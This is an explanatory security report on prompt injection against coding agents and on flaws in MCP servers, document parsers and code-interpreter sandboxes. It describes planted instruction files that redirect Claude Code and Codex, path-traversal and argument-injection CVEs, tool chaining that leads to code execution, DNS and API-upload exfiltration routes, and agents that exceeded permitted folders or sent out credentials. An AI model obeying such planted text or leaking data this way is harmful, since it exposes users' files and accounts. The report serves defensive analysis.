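For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file instructing the agent to save a small settings change that sent its requests to their server instead of Anthropic's. The file described the new address as a company gateway. Each request contained the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the user's computer. From the next session in that folder, their server could also reply in place of the model and send the agent commands. To avoid waiting for a new session, the researchers included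 an instruction to start a helper agent, which connected to their server immediately.

The widely repeated success rates come from the researchers themselves, whom Help Net Security quotes:

| Test | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with the attacker's file | Codex ran the planted command | More than 90% |
| Claude Code, with the researchers' file | The agent made the settings change | About 50% |
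| Claude Code, with a helper agent | Code ran within the same session | About 20% |

Accounts differ on what the 50% measures. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) takes it as the share of tests in which the researchers ran code. Help Net Security applies it to the settings change, as does Marc David, who describes it as the share of tests that leaked a login token. Their reading fits the quotation better, because the researchers said Claude "followed through on this", where "this" means the request to change the settings.

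The figures do not support a direct comparison of the two products. The Codex attack came from a real attacker. The researchers designed the Claude attack themselves after finding Claude much harder to fool, and they report the version that worked. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts or identify the underlying models, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error or tell whether a newer model would behave differently.

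It is also hard to tell how many people the attack could reach. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but elsewhere in the same post it makes the much weaker claim that half of the companies it measured had employees who used these assistants at all. Its customers are companies, so neither figure gives the share of employees who are exposed. VPNLab gives a more concrete number from the same firm, over 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in Downloads.

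Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab, although both advise users to start agents from a project's own folder. Weizman and Samet don't blame the companies. They argue that there is nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page.

But browsers warn users about many known phishing pages, and the vendors could take similar precautions. Windows and macOS already mark many downloaded files as coming from the internet, and an agent could check for that mark before loading a file as instructions. A host could also require a person's approval for any change to the agent's settings. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code normally asks before making a change like the one in the test, and often refuses changes that look wrong. Both precautions would make the agent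 less likely to give a file from a website the same authority as one the user wrote, though neither would detect whether the file is malicious.

Until vendors make such changes, the researchers advise users not to start coding agents in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they did not write. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token and check the agent's settings for servers they did not add.

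### How often agents follow planted text

Reports of software bugs, which developers call issues, are closer to an invoice than AGENTS.md is, because outsiders write them and the agent reads them as material for a task that the user has set. An agent that a user asks to fix an issue may also read its comments, linked PDFs and websites. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) began with six issues from two open-source Python projects and generated 696 malicious variants. The headline success rate was 79%. Because all the variants derive from six issues, this figure is weaker evidence about other projects and other kinds of document than one might expect from 696 variants.

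Agents that look for security flaws have the same weakness. In *Exploit Brief*, researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, describe an attack they built on Claude Code and Codex when used for this purpose. The Claude models were Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and the OpenAI model was GPT-5.5. The attack used an ordinary README, which, The Hacker News (2026) notes, does not trigger the folder-trust warning that guards some configuration files. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

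A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

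Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that refuses a sentence once may refuse it every time, which would make the true figures lower than the table's, and a user who notices a failed attempt can remove the file. But an attacker who rewrites the text after each failure could do better than the table suggests. Weizman and Samet were free to do this when they designed the Claude Code attack. ReadSecBench and *IssueTrojanBench* appear to have used texts prepared in advance, so their rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve against the same agents.

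Retrying takes little effort when the attack is a file. If an AGENTS.md left in Downloads fails to control an agent once, it may succeed the next time someone starts an agent there, and a supplier can send a differently worded invoice every month. To learn its own risk, a company would have to test its agent with its own parser and tools, and let the testers revise their files after each failure.

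## How MCP servers turn file content into actions on a computer

When the accounts agent files an invoice, the model writes the old and new locations, and the filesystem server moves the file. The server is ordinary software and can contain the same bugs that file-handling programs have had for decades. Because the model writes the server's inputs after reading the invoice, a supplier with no connection to the server may be able to exploit such a bug by sending a document.

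### Inputs that a model writes

Each tool has a schema that lists its inputs and the type of each, such as text or a number. Checking calls against the schema catches malformed ones but not dangerous ones, because a dangerous file path, web address or database query is still valid text. The server's own code has to check that a path is in the right folder or that an address belongs to a public website.

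Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, argue that a server should treat every input as though an attacker had written it. In one demonstration, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to repeat text in the form of a tool call. The model refused at first but produced the call when they rephrased the request. The surrounding software then ran the tool with exactly the inputs they had chosen. The model refused again in its next message, after the tool had already run.

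The tools were harmless dummies and a user typed the request, so the demonstration does not show how often a file could cause the same behaviour. A newer model might also be less likely to behave this way. But Ananto and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in six agent frameworks.

### Path traversal, symbolic links and argument injection

An administrator usually limits a file-handling server to certain folders. In path traversal, a file path leads the server outside those folders, often by including `..`, which means "go up one folder". A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another file or folder, and a program that opens the link opens its target. A symbolic-link escape occurs when a link inside a permitted folder points outside it and the server follows the link without checking the destination.

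Suppose the permitted folder is `/work/invoices`. A programmer might compare the text of each requested path with the folder's name and allow any path that begins with the same characters. All four of these requests would pass:

| Requested path | Where it leads | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/invoices/october.pdf` | `/work/invoices/october.pdf` | Yes |
| `/work/invoices/../contracts/draft.pdf` | `/work/contracts/draft.pdf` | No |
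| `/work/invoices-old/march.pdf` | `/work/invoices-old/march.pdf` | No |
| `/work/invoices/latest.pdf`, a link to a contract | `/work/contracts/draft.pdf` | No |

To check a path safely, a server first resolves it, applying every `..` and following every link to find the real destination. It then compares that destination with the permitted folder. It must compare whole folder names, because even after resolution `/work/invoices-old` begins with the characters `/work/invoices`. The server should also open the resolved path instead of the original, since someone could change a link after the check but before the file is opened.

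Argument injection affects tools that work by running another program. Command-line programs typically accept options, which often begin with a dash, in the same place as file names and other data. If a server passes on a value from the model without checking it, the program may treat the value as an option and do something the tool's author didn't intend. Programmers can fix this, unlike prompt injection, with an exact rule about which values are acceptable.

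### Two failed path checks in the filesystem server

Anthropic has maintained a set of reference servers that show developers how to build their own. The filesystem server in this set receives a list of permitted folders when it starts and should refuse any path outside them. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's disclosure for the security company Cymulate, describes two ways around this restriction.

The server compared the beginnings of paths, as in the example above, so permission to use one folder extended to any neighbouring folder whose name began with the permitted folder's name. This flaw, listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, let an attacker list, read and write files, but only if such a folder existed or the attacker could create one.

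The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, had no such limit. The server resolved symbolic links and raised an error when one led outside the permitted folders. But the error-handling code treated the requested file as one that did not exist yet, so it checked only the folder containing the link and allowed the request because that folder was permitted.

This flaw let an attacker read or change any file that the server's account could reach. Changing files can be enough to run code, because operating systems start some programs automatically from files on disk. Beber used the server to write a file that macOS reads when a user logs in, and the computer opened the Calculator at the next login.

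Beber typed the requests to Claude directly and created the link from an ordinary account on the same computer. The attack would be harder to carry out through an invoice, because the server functions that Beber describes do not include creating links. A suitable link would have to exist already or arrive some other way, such as in an unpacked archive.

During the tests, Claude used a folder that was not on its list of permitted folders. It checked the list only afterwards, and remarked that the access might be a security vulnerability.

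Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a corrected version, 2025.7.1, on 1 July. The US National Vulnerability Database gives both flaws a severity of 7.3 out of 10, while Cymulate rated the link flaw 8.4, according to Zealynx's *EscapeRoute Explained*.

### Missing checks in the Git server

Git is a program that records versions of a project's files in a repository. Anthropic's reference Git server gives a model tools for searching, reading and changing repositories. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit through text the model reads, such as a README.

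An administrator could name one repository when starting the server, but the server never checked the paths in tool calls against that setting. The model could therefore work on any repository that the server's account could reach. Another tool could create a repository in any folder, so a model under an attacker's influence could turn a private folder into a repository and then use Git's ordinary tools to read its contents into the context window.

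The remaining flaw was argument injection. The tools for comparing versions and switching between them passed the model's text directly to Git. An attacker could supply an option in place of a version name and make Git write its output over another file. The output was usually empty, so this erased the file's contents.

| Vulnerability | What the server failed to check | Correction |
|---|---|---|
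| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the model was creating a repository | Removal of the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether the model's text named a version or contained an option | Rejection of text that starts with a dash or does not match a real version |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the requested repository was the permitted one | Resolution of both paths, including links, before comparing them |

The Git server ignored its restriction setting entirely, so it gave administrators even less protection than the filesystem server, which checked each path against its list of folders, though badly. Both configurations looked correct, so an administrator could have discovered the problem only by testing the server or reading its code.

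The severity scores depend on the version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Hacker News (2026) gives CVE-2025-68143 a score of 8.8 under version 3, while SOCRadar, a security company, lists it at 6.5. For CVE-2025-68144, Intruder shows 7.1 under version 3.1 and 6.3 under version 4. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives that flaw 6.4 under version 4. Companies comparing these flaws with others in their software should therefore use scores from the same version.

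The fixes took almost six months. Cyata reported the unchecked paths on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked informative the next day. Cyata's researchers then looked for a more direct effect and submitted a second report on 6 July that described the argument injection and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

Version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an entry in a catalogue kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The other two fixes followed in December. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but Cyata recommends 2025.12.18 or later, which is safer.

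Cyata describes the flaws as exploitable in any configuration. This applies to reading and overwriting files. To get the contents of a file the model has read out of the company, an attacker would also need a tool that sends data, such as the email server in the invoice example. Running code required a different kind of additional tool.

### When one server writes what another runs

A Git repository contains a configuration file that can name commands for Git to run while it processes other files. The Git server had no tool for editing this file. The filesystem server could write to it like any other text file, but had no tool for running commands. When a host connected both servers, a model could use the filesystem server to write a command into the configuration file, then make Git run it through a routine call to the Git server.

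Operating systems often require a file to be marked as executable before it can run as a program, and the filesystem server could not add that mark. This did not prevent the attack, because Git passed the configured command directly to the system's command interpreter. Cyata says the attack would also have worked without the filesystem server, using the built-in file-writing tool that many code editors give their agents. Some editors have since restricted that tool.

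Someone who approved each call separately could easily miss the attack, because writing a text file and later recording changes in Git are both normal steps in software development. The danger comes from combining them, so the host would have to consider what the earlier call wrote before allowing the later one.

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem with agents that use several tools. One tool can save data that another later reuses as input, creating a route to a dangerous operation that neither tool provides alone. Five servers already form 20 ordered pairs in which one server's output could become another's input, and longer sequences add more. Testing each server separately would miss all these routes.

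The December fixes confine the Git server to its permitted repository, but the risk appears to remain if the filesystem server can write to that repository's configuration. Cyata advises companies to review which servers run together. An administrator could also block the filesystem server from writing to Git's configuration, even inside a folder the agent needs to edit.

### How common such flaws are

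The reference servers had five known flaws between them, but this does not show how often other developers make similar mistakes. Shi, Fu and colleagues gathered public reports for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. This count depends on which servers people examined and what they chose to report.

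Ananto and colleagues instead searched for flaws systematically. They started with 13,875 records in a public dataset of MCP projects. After removing duplicates, archived projects and those with fewer than ten GitHub stars, they had 2,222. They kept the 1,847 written in Python or JavaScript and found recognisable tools in 1,404. Many of these would not install or start, or needed a password or an outside service. In the end, 273 servers completed at least one tool call.

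The researchers tested these servers by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes and would miss a tool that opens the wrong file, because it usually doesn't crash. ToFu, the fuzzer they built, also uses the description that each tool gives to the model. For example, if a tool is described as opening files "within the workspace", ToFu can try paths outside the workspace and check whether the tool rejects them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selected suitable checks from a fixed collection and proposed initial inputs, but conventional code decided whether a tool had failed a check.

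ToFu spent 60 seconds on each tool, and the researchers ran it for 24 hours on 34 of the servers. It reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reproduced them by hand and read the code to determine what each server was supposed to do, so that they would not count a script-running tool as vulnerable for running a script. They rejected 103 reports and merged 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 vulnerabilities affected 343 tools on 118 servers, since one mistake in shared code can affect several tools:

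| Flaw | Number | What the server did |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returned potentially active markup from the input without neutralising it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Read or wrote files outside the intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Let line breaks in the input create false log entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Connected to addresses that should have been off limits, such as internal systems |
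| Data exfiltration | 5 | Read a sensitive local file and sent out its contents in the same call |
| Command injection | 3 | Ran part of the input as a system command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Failed to delete a file it had created |

The 118 servers with flaws make up 43% of those tested, but the flaws vary widely in severity. Reflected output and log injection account for 173 of the 253 flaws. Returned markup can be dangerous if a browser displays it, and a false log entry can mislead an investigator, but neither gives an attacker direct access to the computer's files. Path traversal, request forgery, exfiltration and command injection account for 79, or 31%. These are closer to what an attacker would need to make an invoice trigger an action on the computer.

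The 43% also comes from an unusual group of servers, which were open source, had attracted some interest and could work without a company account or password. Commercial servers that connect to payroll or customer databases might be safer or less safe, and the study gives little basis for estimating which.

The study probably undercounts flaws in the servers it covered. ToFu ran only about 1,500 of their 3,405 tools, so the 343 affected tools are about 10% of those listed but about 23% of those that ran. Three complete runs also gave partly different results, with 427 to 436 possible flaws each but only 342 common to all three. When the researchers turned on every check for every tool, they confirmed another 13 flaws but also got many more false reports.

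In one confirmed case, a tool for taking screenshots of web pages checked only that its input was a valid address. Addresses can also point to files on the computer itself, and when the researchers supplied such an address, the tool returned a picture of the file. An agent would then have the file's contents in its context window. During fuzzing, one server also deleted files on the test machine outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions that it had not opened.

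Ananto and colleagues tested each tool separately, giving it hostile inputs directly. Their results show what a server would do if a model wrote such an input, but not how often a document would lead a model to write one. The results also exclude flaws that appear only when several tools work together, as in the Git case.

### The dispute over launching local servers

A host can start a local MCP server itself. The host's configuration names a program and its arguments, and the client runs that program. The two then exchange messages through standard input and output, a method called stdio. The security firm Cantina explains that the official software development kits (SDKs) for building MCP applications start whatever command the configuration contains. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore choose a program for the computer to run.

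In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the protocol's design. OX found that an application would run a command from its configuration even if the command did not start a working MCP server, and would report an error only afterwards. OX says it ran commands on six live services belonging to other companies. It also got a test submission into 9 of 11 MCP registries, where users look for servers to install.

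OX estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable and cites more than 150 million downloads. These figures are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could control, because outsiders may not be able to change the configuration of an application built with the downloaded software.

The ten products in OX's list of vulnerabilities are stronger evidence, although two of them share a CVE number. In most cases, the attacker entered a command through a web interface or supplied it in configuration data. Only the entry for Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, involved prompt injection. Text the agent read could lead it to run a command without any action by the user. OX says that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were also vulnerable, but that attacks on them required some user interaction.

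Anthropic disagreed with OX's conclusion. It told OX that the behaviour was not "a valid security vulnerability" because the user must explicitly permit the change to the file, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. The Model Context Protocol documentation similarly classes attacks between a client and a local server as intentional behaviour rather than vulnerabilities, and notes that the two may run with equivalent privileges.

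OX wants the official SDKs to restrict which commands they can run, either with a list of approved commands or by launching only servers declared in a manifest. It argues that tens of thousands of developers cannot be expected to discover the danger on their own, and that one change to the SDKs would protect every application built with them.

Both sides agree that whoever controls the configuration controls which programs run. Anthropic is right that the feature is meant to start programs. Its argument is weaker where it relies on permission, because the host has to ask for it, and the Windsurf case shows that a host may not. In the Downloads-folder attack, Codex similarly added a server to its own settings after reading a planted file. Even when a host asks, the request protects only users who understand the command they are approving.

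OX's proposal would provide a safer default, but a list of approved programs can fail too. Upsonic, one of the products OX lists, allowed only approved programs, but an attacker could bypass this restriction through the arguments of `npx` or `npm`, which can install and run JavaScript packages. To be effective, each approved entry would have to specify the arguments as well as the program.

The two positions lead to different protections against a file meant to change the configuration, and a host could use both. If developers are responsible, as Anthropic says, the host should treat any such change as a request to run a program and show the user the exact command. If the SDK enforced a restriction, as OX wants, it could still block an unapproved command after a hostile file had changed the configuration.

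Administrators can also keep the configuration outside every folder that the agent's tools can write to. Before July 2025, an attacker could have bypassed this protection through the link flaw in the filesystem server, which allowed writes anywhere the server's account had access. Running the server under a separate account without permission to change the host's configuration would have prevented such a write.

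## What happens when parsers and code interpreters open the file

The flaws in the Git and filesystem servers mattered only once a model had written a dangerous input, but a parser runs without the model and opens the invoice before the model has read any of it. An agent with a code interpreter may later open the same file again, using code that the model wrote after seeing part of the contents.

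### What can fail during conversion

A parser converts a file into text or images that a model can use. Depending on the format, it may have to unpack an archive, resolve references to other files, fetch linked content or rebuild saved objects.

Parsers unpack archives more often than users realise, because a modern Word document or Excel workbook is a ZIP archive of smaller files. Each entry in an archive has a name, which can include a path. A program that uses these names without checking them may write files outside its own folder. This is path traversal again, but the file's supplier writes the path directly instead of relying on the model to write it.

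A small archive can also expand into a very large amount of data. DEFLATE, the compression method in most ZIP files, replaces repeated data with short references to earlier data. Each reference can stand for at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits. One compressed byte can therefore expand to at most 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes, and a file full of zeros comes close to that limit. At that ratio, a 10 MB attachment expands to about 10 GB, enough to fill the disk or memory of many servers. A second layer of compression can raise the ratio much further, because the compressed form of a long run of zeros is itself repetitive.

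A limit on upload size would not catch this file. The archive lists the unpacked size of each entry, but the sender can falsify that number, so the parser has to count the bytes as it produces them and stop at a fixed total. It should also limit how many nested archives it opens.

XML, the text format inside Office documents and many electronic invoices, lets an author define an entity, a short name that stands for longer content. An external entity takes its content from a file path or a web address. A parser that resolves the entity reads that file or contacts that address from the company's own machine, which may have access to passwords and internal systems that the supplier cannot reach. Security researchers call this XML external entity injection, or XXE. If the parser includes the result in the extracted text, a private file from the server ends up in the model's context window. Developers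 can usually prevent XXE by turning off external entities, which few business documents need.

Web pages and Office documents can also link to images or templates stored elsewhere. A converter that fetches them sends a request to an address the supplier chose. The request may reveal when the company opened the file, or it may reach an internal system that accepts any request from the company's network. Running the converter without network access prevents both.

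Serialised objects are riskier still. Python's pickle format saves a program's data as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so loading a hostile pickle file runs the attacker's code even if Python has no bug. OpenAI lists pickle as a format its Code Interpreter supports, so only the sandbox limits what such code can do. A company that controls the format can avoid the problem by exchanging figures as CSV or JSON.

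Configuration files that name commands to run can have a similar effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a project's settings file defined a hook, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

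### Two flaws in document-conversion software

Apache Tika is an open-source toolkit that extracts text and metadata from almost any type of file. Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes, compliance tools and document-ingestion pipelines among Tika's uses. The project's advisory, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), announced a critical XML external entity (XXE) flaw in December 2025. PDFs can contain forms written in XFA, an XML format. An attacker could put an external entity in such a form, and Tika would process the entity while extracting text from what looked like an ordinary PDF.

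The flaw already had another number, CVE-2025-54988, and some users thought they had fixed it. The earlier notice named Tika's PDF module because hostile files enter there. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) explains that the faulty code was in the core library, so users who updated only the PDF module were still vulnerable. The fix is in version 3.2.2 of `tika-core`, and the affected versions go back to 1.13. Applications often include Tika as a component, so a company may need to search its software for the core library to find out whether it is exposed.

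The other flaw was in Unstructured, an open-source library that prepares documents for language models. When it extracted attachments from MSG files, Outlook's format for saved emails, it used their names in file paths without sanitising them, according to Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment*. By choosing an attachment's name, an attacker could therefore create or overwrite files anywhere the library had permission to write. As with the filesystem server, writing the right file can be enough to run code.

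MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*, the official record, gives version 0.18.18 as the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) dates the advisory to 3 February 2026. An assessment dated 4 February in MITRE's record lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total and the attack as automatable. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-64712* gives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The flaw affects only applications that turn on attachment processing for MSG files, so that score does not apply equally to every user. An accounts department would probably want attachment processing on, since invoices usually arrive as attachments. Corgea advises anyone who cannot update to turn the setting off for untrusted messages or to check the attachment names separately.

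Neither attack involves the model, so training a model to resist injected instructions won't prevent either one. Developers can limit the damage by running the converter under a separate account that can read only the incoming file and write only to an output folder.

### How a code interpreter opens a file

Suppose the supplier attaches a spreadsheet with 40,000 line items, too many for the model to read directly. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes how its interpreter would handle such a file:

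1. The application uploads the spreadsheet, and the platform copies it into a container, an isolated environment with its own files. This happens even if the model never runs any code.
2. The model decides that computation would help and writes a Python program to open the spreadsheet.
3. The platform runs the program in the container, where a library parses the file.
4. Anything the program prints goes back to the model, along with error messages and a code that indicates success or failure.
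5. The model reads this output and either answers the user or writes another program.

The interpreter runs code that the model writes after seeing the request and perhaps part of the file, so nobody has reviewed it, whereas a conversion library's developers could test its code before the file arrived. As with other tools that run on the provider's servers, the developer's application normally cannot inspect the code before it runs.

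The model also chooses the parser. Anthropic's container has at least three Python libraries that can read PDFs and several programs for unpacking archives. The model may choose a different library from the one that converted the file to text, so a host that checked the converted text for hidden instructions would also have to check the output of the program the model runs.

That output gives text in the file a second chance to influence the model. The program might print column headings, a few sample rows or an error message that quotes a cell, and any of these could contain an instruction. For very large PDFs, it may be the first chance. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, the model in the Claude apps can process a PDF over 30 MB through code without loading it into the context window. The model would then see only what its programs printed.

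Newer versions of Anthropic's interpreter also let code in the container call the other tools in the request. An instruction in the spreadsheet could then influence a program that sends many emails in a loop. The host would need to apply its approval rules to each call the program makes, including ones the model did not write individually.

### Files and credentials

Anthropic's sandbox confines code to a workspace inside the container, isolated from the host computer and other containers. Code that the model writes in response to a hostile invoice cannot read the company's own disk. It can still read or change anything else in the same container, so if an application loads the whole day's invoices together, code prompted by one supplier's invoice can read or change the other suppliers' files.

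Interpreters that run on a user's computer need access to some of its files to be useful. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access the agent's configuration folder and a folder the user has selected. Cowork can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletion. Read-only access would stop a program from altering an invoice but not from copying it.

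Anthropic moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside it and partly because some needed databases on the user's computer. A flaw in how a local filesystem server handles paths could therefore expose files that the interpreter cannot reach.

Credentials need their own boundary, because code that has a password or access key can use it wherever it is valid. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents, generated code can read values that a developer puts in the environment. OpenAI tells developers to put secrets in a vault, which keeps the real values outside the sandbox. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a limited token for one session.

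The code interpreter from Amazon Web Services (AWS) can inherit permissions from an account role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that one default role could include full access to a database service and stored secrets, and read access to every storage bucket in the account. Code running with that role could retrieve confidential data through ordinary authorised requests, without escaping the sandbox.

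The model may do little to protect credentials that an agent can reach. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine setup steps, but it also asked the agent to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had less reason to be suspicious than if it had come from an invoice. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access reliably stop this attack.

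### Network access

The container behind Anthropic's developer interface has no internet access. OpenAI lets developers disable the network for a container or limit it to a list of domains, but its hosted agent sandboxes allow outbound connections unless a template sets another policy. In the Claude apps, network access also depends on the plan. Anthropic's help page gives two conflicting defaults for Team plans, so administrators should check the setting.

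Code in a sandbox may be able to send an invoice to an attacker even when the network is turned off. Two disclosures in March 2026 described sandboxes that still let data out through the domain name system (DNS). Before a program contacts a website, it asks DNS for the site's numerical address. That query can pass through several servers to one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data hidden in the domain name, even if the program never connects to the site.

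BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that code in this mode could still make DNS queries, although AWS had advertised it as providing "complete isolation". An attacker could use the queries to send data out and the replies to send commands back, gaining interactive control of the sandbox. After the disclosure, AWS took further steps, and BeyondTrust reported in April that data could no longer leave this way.

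Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found a similar route out of ChatGPT's code sandbox. A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI closed the route on 20 February, before Check Point published its findings, and there is no evidence that anyone used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News (2026).

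Anthropic warns that MCP connections can still carry data when the interpreter's network access is off. For example, if the accounts agent reads a confidential total from its program's output and writes it into an email, the email server sends it from outside the sandbox.

### Time, memory and persistence

Limits on time and memory reduce the damage from files that consume too many resources. Anthropic gives each container 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and one processor, and it stops tool calls that run too long. The archive that unpacks to 10 GB would fill that disk when it was about half unpacked. The task would fail, but other customers' containers should keep running. OpenAI's containers have 1 GB of memory by default, and developers can choose up to 64 GB. These limits do little to prevent data theft, because copying a confidential file may take only a second.

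Whether a hostile file can affect later work depends on how long the container's data lasts. OpenAI discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer supplies the identifier of an earlier one, which can be reused for up to 30 days after its creation. In some configurations, the values in the Python program's memory also survive.

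Reusing a container saves the agent from loading the same files again, but it also preserves any script that an earlier invoice led the model to create, or any data it led the model to alter. A new container for each supplier would prevent this, but it would not remove changes saved elsewhere, such as in the agent's long-term memory, a mounted folder or an instruction file like CLAUDE.md, which the next session may load.

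### A leak through Anthropic's own address

An attacker can sometimes send data out through a destination that the sandbox deliberately allows. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described such an attack in October 2025. By default, Claude's interpreter could then contact only a short list of sites, mainly to install software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's API. The API accepts file uploads, and the API key in a request determines which account receives the file.

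In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a malicious document. Instructions in the document led Claude to retrieve the user's most recent conversation, save it in the sandbox and use the attacker's key to upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, and the attacker could make several. The attack worked at the first attempt, but Claude refused many later versions before the researcher found another that worked.

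The researcher reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. On 30 October, it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and said a process error had led to the closure. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could leak data, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. An upload may finish before the user has read what Claude is doing, so this advice offers weak protection.

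Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor used the same route in January 2026 to take files from another product, Claude Cowork. Cowork's network filter checked only where each request was going, and the destination was on its list of allowed sites.

Anthropic then added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Embrace The Red had recommended a similar restriction in October, suggesting that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic now says that approving a domain grants access to every function the domain offers. A company would therefore need to check, for each domain on its list, whether an outsider can have an account there and receive data through it.

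### How often models run harmful code

Resource exhaustion is the subject of Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, a test of seven models with hosted interpreters. Chua wrote 120 tasks that demanded a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty went to the models as plain requests. The other 60 appeared in 20 innocent-sounding settings each, such as calibrating a server, for a total of 1,260 prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the results:

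| Model | Refused | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model asked a question, suggested a safer task or wrote code that did not do what the prompt asked.

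The refusal rates are less alarming than they look, because Chua kept the tasks within the normal limits of hosted interpreters and a model could reasonably accept many of them. One task was to create a million small data tables and report the memory used. Chua partly attributes the Gemini models' many timeouts to Google's 30-second limit, and in those cases the sandbox worked as intended. The scoring is also open to question, because GPT-4.1 judged every model's results, including its own, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that Chua reported no measure of agreement between raters. Chua concludes that innocent settings weaken the models' defences, but o4-mini refused the disguised requests more often than the plain ones.

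In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) tested attacks closer to a hostile invoice. They ran 25 risky scenarios, including reading sensitive files and deleting data, on two open-source interpreters with several models. After each attempt, they inspected the container for changes, because a model may refuse in words and still run the code. Plain-language attacks succeeded on average 59.4% of the time when they were in the user's own request and 71.8% when they came through tool output.

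The difference comes almost entirely from how Ba and colleagues set up one of the interpreters. In OpenCodeInterpreter, they replaced the model's program with the attacker's, so the model had no chance to refuse, and 76.5% of these attacks succeeded. In OpenInterpreter, they put the hostile text in the output of earlier code, and the model had to write the harmful program itself, as it would after reading text from a spreadsheet. These attacks succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for direct requests. These models were therefore about as likely to act on a program's output as on a direct request from the user.

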